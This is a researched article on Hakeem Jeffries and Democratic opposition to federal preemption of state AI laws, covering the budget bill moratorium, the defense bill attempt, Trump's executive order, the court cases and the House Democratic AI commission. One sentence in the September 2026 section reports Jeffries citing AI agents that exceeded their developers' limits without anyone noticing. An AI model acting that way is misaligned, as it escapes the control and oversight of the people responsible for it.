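# Hakeem Jeffries and Democratic opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws

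## Three attempts to block state AI laws: the budget bill, the defense bill and the executive order

Hakeem Jeffries, a Democrat from Brooklyn, New York, has led his party in the US House of Representatives since January 2023. As minority leader, he cannot bring a bill to the floor or stop a united majority, but he can set his party's position, appoint its members to panels and bargain when the majority needs Democratic votes. Between May and December 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and President Donald Trump tried three times to keep states from regulating artificial intelligence. The first two attempts, in a budget bill and a defense bill, failed in Congress. The third was an executive order, which does not by itself override state laws.

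They wanted preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict, and Congress can also expressly bar states by statute from regulating a subject. A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation only where Congress has given it the authority. Preemption usually replaces state standards with a federal one, but Congress had almost no federal standard for AI.

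The main exception in May 2025 was a bipartisan bill, then awaiting Trump's signature, that toughened penalties for sharing real or AI-generated intimate images without consent (Fortune, 2025). States had moved much faster. The Platte Institute's *Changes in AI Regulations* found AI bills in all 50 states over two years and enacted laws in 38. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 such bills in 2025, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). These totals include anything AI-related, so they overstate how many bills would bind companies that build AI models. Even so, nearly all the country's AI-specific rules came from the states.

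### The budget bill

The first attempt was one subsection of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package at the center of Trump's agenda. Section 43201 gave the Commerce Department money to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c), headed "Moratorium," would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems." The last term also covers software that helps decide who gets a job, an apartment or a public benefit. States could still have passed such laws, but the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) observed that few would bother if they could not enforce them.

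The ban would have let states keep enforcing laws whose main purpose and effect was to clear obstacles to AI, and general laws that treated AI like any other system doing the same job. Before the floor vote, House Republicans narrowed the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported. Neither change would have helped a state whose AI law relied on civil fines, as many do. Ordinary preemption displaces state rules that conflict with federal ones, but this clause threatened to leave no room for local rules at all, according to Hung (2026), a law journal article.

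The House passed the package on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214. Every Democrat who voted opposed it, as did two Republicans. The vote is weak evidence of members' views on AI, because the package covered taxes, Medicaid and immigration, and the House never voted on the moratorium separately. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, was soon among those who said they would reject the final bill if the AI language stayed in.

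In the Senate, the provision risked violating the Byrd Rule. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate. The Byrd Rule excludes provisions from reconciliation bills if they are mainly about something other than the budget, and a flat ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends federal money. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who wanted a single national rule, told reporters in May that he was not sure the House version could survive.

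Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal funding. His June 5 text tied the ban to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. The bill would add $500 million to the program, which the Commerce Department could withhold from states that regulated AI. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the condition once the committee specified that it did not cover the full $42 billion, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

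Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, maintained that the redraft still held all $42 billion hostage. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, interprets the final drafts as endangering BEAD money only for states that chose to take a share of the new $500 million. A state could decline the new money and keep its laws, but one that accepted it might have put its existing broadband grant at risk too.

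Opposition came from both parties and was heaviest in the states. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side, listed 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general against the provision, along with groups as politically distant as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress. Among Republican senators, Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to federal overreach, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee worried about the provision's effect on child safety laws and laws protecting recording artists from imitation.

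Over the last weekend of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. The moratorium would shrink to five years, and states could still enforce "generally applicable" laws on matters such as child safety online, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But those laws could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden," so a child safety law would have lost its protection if a court found that it burdened AI companies too heavily. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, warned that the phrase would lead to lawsuits and fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favored the moratorium, thought the wider exemption made those laws more likely to survive. Cantwell called the compromise another giveaway to technology companies.

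Blackburn abandoned it in less than a day. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said on the Senate floor, listing privacy and copyright bills that Congress had not passed while states acted. She joined Cantwell, Ed Markey of Massachusetts and fellow Republican Susan Collins of Maine on an amendment to delete the moratorium. Early on July 1, 2025, after an all-night voting session, the Senate adopted it 99–1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no. The House passed the amended package 218–214 two days later, with all Democrats and two Republicans against, and Trump signed it on July 4.

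Opponents of preemption have cited the 99–1 vote ever since, but it is weaker evidence of opposition to preemption than they suggest. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, as did Moreno, who had said in May, "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states." The moratorium was probably lost once Blackburn withdrew her support, and senators who liked the idea had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working on it, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington: "hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end." Democrats did not present the vote as a rejection of federal AI law either. Cantwell said it gave Congress time to write a national framework. The episode does show that a ban on state AI laws, without federal rules to replace them, could not hold enough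 Republican votes, even in a bill that needed no Democratic ones.

### The defense bill

Four and a half months later, Republican leaders turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy each year. Members often attach unrelated measures to it because Congress treats it as a bill it must pass. On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News that the leadership was looking to add language blocking state AI laws. Trump endorsed the plan the next day on Truth Social, his social network. He asked for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes," either in the NDAA or in a separate bill, and warned that China would otherwise catch up. The leaders had released no text when Quinlan reported on the plan that week.

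The NDAA gave Democrats more leverage than the budget bill had. Reconciliation rules do not cover it, so in practice it needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans held 53 seats. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the AI language a "poison pill," an addition that could kill the whole bill. House Democrats, including Jeffries, also opposed it. Republicans were again divided. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported on December 1 that House leaders were pushing the moratorium at Trump's request, that some Republicans disliked it, and that congressional leaders would not let it stop the defense bill from passing.

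Scalise backed down the next day, telling reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. "But we're still looking at other places," he added. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) described the outcome as a defeat for a coalition of technology companies and for the White House's AI chief, David Sacks. It left open whether a preemption clause with real federal standards could have drawn Democratic votes, since nobody had offered one.

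### The executive order

The White House already had a fallback. A draft executive order had leaked in November, while the NDAA talks were under way, and Trump signed a close relative of it on December 11, 2025. "They can't go to California, New York and various other places," he said of companies seeking approval, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). The full text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigns work to several parts of the government:

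| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and refer some to the task force | 90 days |
| 5 | Commerce Department; all agencies | Make listed states ineligible for some BEAD money; consider similar conditions on other discretionary grants | 90 days for BEAD; none for other grants |
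| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that alter a model's "truthful outputs" | 90 days |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft a proposal for Congress that preempts conflicting state laws | None |

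The BEAD money at stake is the program's non-deployment funds, which states had planned to spend on things other than building networks. Bullock put the likely total at more than $21 billion, compared with $500 million in Cruz's bill. Any state with a disfavored law could lose this money, even if it had not opted in to anything.

Section 8 tells the advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or the state's own use of AI. That exemption applies only to the proposal to Congress. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Sacks said at the signing that the administration would leave child safety laws alone. Outside that proposal, however, the order leaves this to officials' discretion.

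Democrats objected that only Congress, not the president, can preempt state law, and that Congress had just declined twice to do so. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws." This is legally correct, and Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, agreed, but he added that the order does not claim that power. The administration's theory is that it can reach much the same result indirectly, by suing states, attaching conditions to grants and reading existing federal statutes to cover AI. Each of these approaches must be legally valid on its own, and in December 2025 Bullock thought most of them were weak.

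The order's leading argument for the lawsuits is that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument hard to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), where it held that a state law generally survives such a challenge unless it deliberately favors in-state businesses over outsiders. The AI laws at issue apply to in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. Supporters of the argument rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which courts can still strike down a neutral law if its burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Judges would then have to decide that a state legislature had misjudged the value of its own safety law, and Bullock doubted that they would.

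The FCC route looked worse because the commission regulates telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, called the attempt a "Quixotic exercise in futility."

The legality of the grant conditions was the hardest to judge. Congress set a formula for dividing the BEAD money and did not authorize the Commerce Department to withhold it over AI policy. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island had struck down a comparable attempt to tie transportation grants to immigration enforcement. But the BEAD statute shields the department's decisions from much ordinary court review, so states might struggle to get a hearing on the merits. Bullock said no one knew whether the condition was legal. He considered it the part of the order most likely to change what states do, because a legislature that depends on federal broadband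 money may drop a bill rather than spend years in court. Adam Billen of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, told LAist that the chilling effect would be large even if courts threw out every part of the order.

### Colorado, the FTC and the courts

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the only state law that the order names, was the first test. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in important decisions did not discriminate unlawfully. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act in April 2026, and on April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the suit. It was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department alleged that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies guard against unintended differences in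 outcome between groups while exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity. The department did not rely on the commerce argument or preemption.

No judge considered that claim. The same day, xAI, the department and Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines. A magistrate judge put enforcement of the law on hold until after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements."

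Colorado's retreat is weak evidence that the executive order worked, because Colorado was the state most likely to retreat without federal pressure. Polis, a Democrat, had criticized the 2024 act since signing it and had even supported broad federal preemption as a way to get rid of it. Federal pressure may well have hurried the legislature.

The FTC's policy statement came nearly four months late, and only as a proposal, which the commission voted 2–0 on July 1, 2026, to release for public comment. Under the proposal, companies that secretly steer an AI system's answers toward goals its users did not ask for may be deceiving those users, which federal law forbids. The FTC (2026) argued that a state law that pushes companies to do so is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme," and gave Colorado as its example. Reporters disagreed about which Colorado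 law it meant. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described the target as rules the state had already repealed, while PPC Land (2026) reported that it was the revised act.

Bullock had pointed out a gap in the theory before the commission adopted it. The 2024 act prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful, and nothing in it required a false answer. He could find no earlier case in which the FTC had used its deception authority to override a state civil rights or consumer law. A policy statement generally has no preemptive force, but a company fighting a state law could cite it in court.

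ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, found no sign that the administration had carried out its threat to withhold funds from states over their AI laws. It also found that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Many of the new bills were narrower than Colorado's first act, but the report attributed this to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader ones.

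The few court rulings so far have favored the states, in cases that xAI brought. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026), a federal judge in Los Angeles refused in March 2026 to halt a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data. The judge found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win on free speech or any other constitutional ground.

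The second case was in Minnesota, where legislators had voted 197 to 1 to ban AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people. In August, the Justice Department filed a statement that took no position on whether the court should block the law, but argued that the ban went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The case was awkward for an administration that had promised to leave child safety laws alone, because Minnesota's attorney general was defending the ban partly on the ground that people use these tools to make child sexual abuse material.

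On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. He wrote that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State," according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He also faulted xAI for waiting almost three months after the law passed to sue. He did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026), so xAI can still win the case.

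Neither ruling tested the legal theories in the executive order. On November 29, 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC would get a court decision before Congress wrote a statute. The White House had sent Congress its legislative framework in March, as section 8 of the order required. From January 2027, any such statute will have to pass a House with a Democratic majority.

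## What Jeffries has said and done

Jeffries has often said that Congress should regulate AI, but he has said much less about whether a federal law should override state ones, a question few people were asking in early 2025. That February, at an event for Hispanic journalists in Washington, Axios (2025) asked him how House Democrats would approach AI policy. He said Ted Lieu of California would keep leading their work, so that the country could enjoy AI's medical benefits with "legislative guardrails to stop bad actors."

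Lieu is vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus. In the previous Congress, he and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led a bipartisan task force on AI. Jeffries and Speaker Mike Johnson convened it, according to a press release published by ALXnow from Don Beyer of Virginia, a task force member. Jeffries says it grew out of his work with Johnson's predecessor, Kevin McCarthy. House Republicans did not continue the task force in 2025, a decision Jeffries has complained about ever since.

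### The budget bill and the defense bill

There is no known public statement by Jeffries against the 2025 moratorium itself, although he may have mentioned it on the House floor. He knew about it, since a bipartisan group of Members of the California Legislature (2025) wrote to him and Johnson on May 20, two days before the House first voted on the budget bill, to express "strong concerns" about the ban. Jeffries voted with his party against the whole bill. His best-known act of opposition to it was a floor speech of more than eight hours on July 3, two days after the Senate removed the moratorium.

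The Democrats who attacked the AI provision by name came mainly from the committees that handle technology, including Cantwell in the Senate and Doris Matsui of California in the House. Matsui, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce subcommittee for communications and technology, organized a letter from California members to Senate leaders on June 5. The members called it "misguided" to assume that the United States could not lead in AI if states protected their residents, according to the Office of Doris Matsui's *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (2025). This division of labor is unsurprising, since a party leader opposing a bill about taxes and Medicaid had little reason to dwell on one subsection that his committee members were already fighting.

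Jeffries also condemned that year's defense bill. In *Leader Jeffries Statement on the Reckless National Defense Authorization Act* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2025), he accused Republicans of denying debate on substantive Democratic amendments and of targeting service members' health care. He did not mention AI in the statement, which he issued on September 11, more than two months before Scalise proposed using the bill to block state AI laws.

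After Scalise made his proposal, other Democrats took public positions before Jeffries did. Members of the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose any such language in the defense bill. On November 26, the Office of Doris Matsui (2025) released a letter to Jeffries and the three other top leaders in Congress. Its signers declared "strong opposition" to both a moratorium in the NDAA and the executive order the White House was considering.

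When reporters asked Jeffries about the NDAA proposal at a press conference on December 1, he said it "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet" (S&P Global, 2025). Scalise had announced the idea two weeks earlier, so Jeffries most likely meant that Republican leaders had not yet given him a text to negotiate. Jeffries opposed the plan, but in this answer he neither ruled out preemption nor named terms on which he might accept it.

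The next day, Scalise gave up on using the defense bill, but some Democrats kept writing to Jeffries. In a December 3 letter to Johnson and Jeffries, published by the Office of Rep. Ross (2025), members warned that a moratorium in the NDAA "or another unrelated legislative vehicle" would wipe out state protections for women and girls against AI-facilitated harassment and abuse.

### The Commission and the executive order

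On December 9, two days before Trump signed the executive order, Jeffries announced the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Its job is to "develop policy expertise" with the technology industry, other interested groups and the House committees responsible for AI, according to the Office of Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). The commission is a party body, so it cannot hold official hearings or send bills to the floor. Jeffries invited every House Democrat to take part and reserved key roles for those who had served on the old task force.

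He named Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina as co-chairs. Zoe Lofgren of California and Frank Pallone of New Jersey joined them as co-chairs because they are the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, respectively. Those two committees would handle much of any AI legislation, so their support matters if the Commission's work is to become law.

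In his part of the announcement, Jeffries praised the "brilliance and ingenuity" of American AI companies and said it was important that they continue to thrive. He also wanted Congress to consider policies against "bad actors." He complained that Republicans had "abandoned" the bipartisan task force, and offered the Commission as a way for Democrats to carry on. He did not mention state laws, but Pallone wrote that Congress should learn from state and local governments rather than impose "blanket moratoriums."

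Jeffries's stated reason for the Commission was the end of the task force, but it is reasonable to infer from the timing that he was also responding to the preemption campaign, as some reporters did. A news article that Lieu's office republished as *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026) linked the Commission to Democrats' need for a fuller party platform on AI while Republicans kept trying to override state laws.

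He was more direct about the executive order. Trump "doesn't have the authority to do it," he told The Pavlovic Today, a political news site, and "ultimately it's going to get struck down in court." He compared Trump to a "wannabe king" and called for a thoughtful approach instead of "a my-way-or-the-highway executive order." Courts have not yet ruled on the order's main legal theories.

These remarks are Jeffries's clearest on any of the three attempts, but they concern who may override state laws and how. A Democrat who wanted Congress to preempt those laws could have made the same remarks. On the day of the signing, Lofgren called the order unlawful and said that a president worried about contradictory state laws could work with both parties in Congress on a federal standard, according to the Office of Zoe Lofgren's *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025).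 Jeffries did not say whether he wanted a federal standard that would replace state laws.

### Critics of the Commission

The Commission drew criticism on its first day. Shaw and Moore (2025) wrote in *The Democrats’ New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies*, an article for the investigative outlet Sludge, that the Commission's leaders were among the House Democrats with the closest ties to the industry. Gottheimer held stock worth up to tens of millions of dollars in technology companies that were pushing to block state AI laws. He had also helped introduce a bill to let banks and other financial firms test AI products with looser rules and less fear of enforcement. Lofgren had received more money from the internet industry over her career than all but one other current House Democrat.

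In a letter dated January 8, 2026, the Revolving Door Project (2026), which monitors corporate influence on government, and 11 other groups told Jeffries they were disappointed by his choices and asked him to appoint members with "pro-consumer, pro-worker policy records." The groups objected that Lofgren had sided with Google against AI safety legislation in California, that Lieu had publicly cautioned against regulating AI quickly, and that Foushee had reportedly helped write an industry-friendly agenda for the New Democrat Coalition, a group of moderate House Democrats.

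Their most relevant evidence was a quotation from Gottheimer, one of the Commission's own leaders, who had told Politico that House Democrats "are not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs." Stock and donations can give a member a reason to favor the industry, but they do not establish what that member will support. Gottheimer was saying that he could accept overriding some state laws. Whether that is a concession to the industry depends on how wide the carve-outs are, which the quotation doesn't specify.

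Although some saw Jeffries's warmth toward AI companies as a fault, *A Salute to Hakeem Jeffries’ Wise AI Stand*, from the Lexington Institute think tank, praised his "effusive" tone. It grouped him with Trump and the Democratic governors Gavin Newsom of California and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania as enthusiasts for AI.

Neither Jeffries nor the co-chairs seem to have replied publicly to the letter. The three co-chairs were still leading the Commission in June, and their actions that month are the closest thing to a reply. When Trump issued an order on June 2 that relied on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily, Gottheimer said it "lacks real teeth," according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). He wanted to require companies to share with the government any models that have dangerous capabilities. The Commission also refused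 to support a bipartisan draft bill that would have preempted some state laws for three years. Neither position suggests a panel that simply follows the industry's wishes. But Gottheimer did not withdraw his remark about carve-outs, and the critics' concern about preemption was separate from whether he would back safety rules.

Lieu said the Commission's statement on the draft "only speaks for itself," not for party leaders or the wider caucus, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). He also promised that by the end of the year the Commission would have "a framework to propose to Leader Jeffries" for use if Democrats won the House. The Commission therefore advises Jeffries, who can reject its proposals.

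### From "thoughtful" to "urgent"

Jeffries's statements in the first half of 2026 were mostly about Trump's handling of AI. In February, the Defense Department was in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over how the military could use them. In *Leader Jeffries Statement on Trump Administration's Attack on Civil Liberties* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2026), he said the administration wanted AI for mass surveillance of Americans and praised the company for having "courageously pushed back." He defended Anthropic on grounds of privacy and free enterprise. The dispute did not involve state AI laws.

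On June 2, at a CNBC summit of chief executives, Jeffries gave his fullest account of the federal AI legislation he wanted. He said any AI law had to be "bipartisan and thoughtful and as comprehensive as possible." He called Trump's new voluntary order "incomplete" and said the task would fall to Congress. Democrats would work to resume the bipartisan process in the next Congress, which meets in January 2027, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *Leader Jeffries at CNBC CEO Summit* (2026).

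Jeffries also said he believed House Republicans "were ordered to kill" the task force because Trump wanted to dominate the issue and thought it could be "the new crypto for him." He gave no evidence for this in the published remarks, and by late September he was stating it as fact.

The remarks that Jeffries's office published from the summit do not indicate how he wanted a federal AI law to treat state laws, even though the draft bill with a three-year preemption clause was about to appear and had already drawn criticism. Congress could set a national minimum and let states go further, forbid them to go beyond the federal standard, or override their laws on some subjects and leave the rest alone. Any of these laws could be bipartisan and comprehensive.

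Jeffries's tone changed in September. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had publicly warned that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. On September 13, Jeffries told ABC's *This Week* that Congress needed "to begin to act urgently." He wanted decisive action to "slow down the pace of development" so that AI would proceed safely, and added that company chief executives had recently acknowledged the need to slow down. He said House Democrats would make AI a "high priority" at a meeting that Tuesday (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026).

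Jeffries's position had changed considerably. Nine months earlier he had stressed that American AI companies should continue to thrive, and in June he had been content to wait until the next Congress to pick up the work. Now he wanted to slow those companies down soon. In the reported interview, he did not name a bill, explain how the government would slow them, or say whether states should have a part in it.

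Three days later 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, wrote to Johnson asking him to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Lieu led the letter with Sam Liccardo and George Whitesides of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026). Johnson signaled the same day that the recess would go ahead. Lieu, Trahan, Beyer and Sara Jacobs of California also held a separate press conference that day and wrote to Johnson and Jeffries. All four said voluntary self-audits by AI developers were not enough.

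Jeffries took up the cause of the 107-member letter, though he did not lead it and Stan does not report whether he signed it. On September 17, the day the recess was due to start, he appeared with his deputies Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar to press for action. He called AI safety a serious issue and described a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Democrats could not keep the House in session against the Speaker's wishes, so the demand was partly a campaign message seven weeks before the midterm elections. But it publicly committed the leadership to holding votes on AI, which Jeffries had not previously demanded on any timetable.

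Trump met AI executives at the White House and backed a voluntary safety agreement with the industry. Jeffries called the agreement "entirely unenforceable" and said it would allow the industry "to police itself," according to Prior (2026), in *Hakeem Jeffries Slams Trump's Hands-Off Approach To AI Safety*. He pointed to cases of AI agents exceeding their developers' limits without anyone noticing. He said of Republicans, "They want no regulation." He and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, pressed the administration to explain how it would respond to threats from AI.

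Jeffries also argued that Congress should act before the current session ends. The House was away until after the election, which left a few weeks in November and December. Republicans held the majority, and their Speaker agreed with Trump that the industry should take the lead. Jeffries's demand had little chance of producing a law in 2026, but it makes it harder for him to delay action on AI in 2027.

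### The nomination for Speaker

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and voters had given them some reason to act on AI. In an NBC News Election Day survey, more than half of respondents called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and those voters chose Democrats by 64 percent to 34 (Mesa, 2026, *Democrats’ AI Dilemma*, *Newsweek*). Two weeks after the election, McQue (2026) expected AI regulation to be a major priority for the new Congress and the Trump administration to resist it (*Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, NPR).

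On November 18 House Democrats nominated Jeffries for Speaker by 251 votes to 11. He ran unopposed, although some incoming progressives had earlier declined to commit to supporting him. The full House will vote in January. After the nomination he listed his priorities as lower costs for groceries, gas and housing, more affordable health care, and investigations of the Trump administration. *List of Democrats Who Voted Against Hakeem Jeffries for House Speaker* (Skinner, Mesa and Miller, 2026) does not mention AI among them. His short victory statement is a poor guide to what the House will take up, however, and in September he had called AI a "high priority."

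The next day, the Washington Sun reported that one of Jeffries's aides had used Claude to build a program called Caucus Pulse, which read lawmakers' social media posts and drafted lines for Jeffries to use. After Coxon's warning in September, the program had produced a memo advising Jeffries to pursue "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill," and to avoid repeating Coxon's concerns because Anthropic donated to Democrats. Jeffries's office told *Newsweek* that he had not known about the program or used its material, and that the aide had built it as a personal experiment.

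The memo therefore doesn't show what Jeffries thinks. On television that month, in the same week as Coxon's warning, he endorsed a slowdown, more or less the opposite of what the memo advised. The progressive outlet Truthout criticized him on other grounds, contrasting his warnings about AI with the donations he had received from the technology industry. These included $150,000 from executives at the defense company Anduril and $44,300 from an executive at the data company Palantir, as Mesa noted.

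Between his nomination and early December, Jeffries made no widely reported statement on preemption or on any AI bill. He could leave the question to Lieu and the committees as minority leader because Republicans decided what came to a vote. As Speaker, he would largely control the House floor, and members would expect him to choose among bills that treat state laws differently. The framework Lieu promised him is due by the end of December.

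## The case for overriding state laws, and two Democratic answers

Jay Obernolte was arguing for a national AI law three months before House Republicans proposed the moratorium. At a technology conference in February 2025, he called AI "very clearly an interstate commerce issue," according to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws* (2025). Developers usually release the same model nationwide, so many states' rules can apply to one product. Google has "buildings full of lawyers" to work through those rules, he said, but "two people in a garage trying to start the next Google" do not. He saw data privacy as a warning, because Congress never passed a general privacy law, states wrote their own, and businesses had to follow them all.

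Business groups made the same argument while the Senate was considering the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collected endorsements from the US Chamber of Commerce, manufacturers, retailers and start-up groups. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called the cost of following many states' rules "a complete barrier to entry." The National Retail Federation wanted a pause so that Congress could learn from the states and then set national standards.

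Supporters also worry that a single large state could set policy for everyone. The R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy* calls this the "California effect", in which California's market is so big that its rules spread elsewhere. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* adds that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are all based in California. Texas voters could then live under AI rules written by legislators they cannot vote out. The article's main example, though, is SB 1047, a California bill on developers' liability that Governor Newsom vetoed.

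Scalise argued in December 2025 that states like California could "wreck the ability to innovate," as Europe had, while companies were deciding where to invest $5 billion or $10 billion at a time, according to PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025). Other Republicans emphasized competition with China. "It is pass/fail versus China," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters at the signing of the executive order, Bloomberg Law reported. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws," according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

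Trump and Cruz also objected on political grounds. Trump wrote in the order, published in the Federal Register, that states increasingly make companies build "ideological bias" into their models. Cruz accused Colorado of requiring audits to check that AI systems met diversity goals, according to MeriTalk.

Cruz calls himself "a ferocious believer in federalism," but he thinks the Constitution gives Congress the job of regulating commerce between states so that their rules do not collide. That is a strong argument that Congress has the power to act. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) goes further in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, arguing that many state AI bills risk violating the Constitution even if Congress does nothing, because they burden other states too heavily. The Supreme Court's 2023 pork ruling makes that claim much harder to win. The firm also proposes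 that Congress govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses of AI within their borders, and this proposal does not depend on the claim that state bills are unconstitutional.

"We can't preempt something with nothing," Obernolte said in February 2025, but the moratorium his committee approved that May would have preempted state laws without federal rules to replace them. A year later he explained that it had been "a messaging amendment" and that he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). He said the aim was to establish that the federal government should go first and define which areas belong to the states. By then he wanted preemption and federal rules in the same bill. Cruz, however, had spent weeks rewriting the moratorium so that it could become law.

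Scalise has been less specific. In June 2026 he told reporters that he wanted to preempt "bad local policies," but he did not say which laws he meant or how long preemption would last, Roll Call reported.

### Democrats who want to keep state laws in force

Many Democrats answer that state laws are the only protection people have. The Congressional Progressive Caucus gave this reason for opposing preemption in the defense bill, citing faulty facial recognition and chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. *Clarke Leads Letter Calling for Exclusion of AI Moratorium in FY26 NDAA* (Office of Rep. Clarke, 2025) describes a letter to the Armed Services committees in which Yvette Clarke of New York and 43 colleagues used almost the same words. They called a moratorium "wildly irresponsible given the lack of any federal legislation."

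Deborah Ross of North Carolina and eight other members described more concretely what people could lose. In a letter, they counted 44 states with laws against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people (Office of Rep. Ross, 2025). North Dakota had also banned using AI-powered robots to stalk or harass someone. They warned that a moratorium would wipe out such protections, but this was a prediction, since Republican leaders had not released a text. The House's 2025 moratorium exempted criminal laws, which would probably have saved some of these protections, but the Senate version dropped the exemption.

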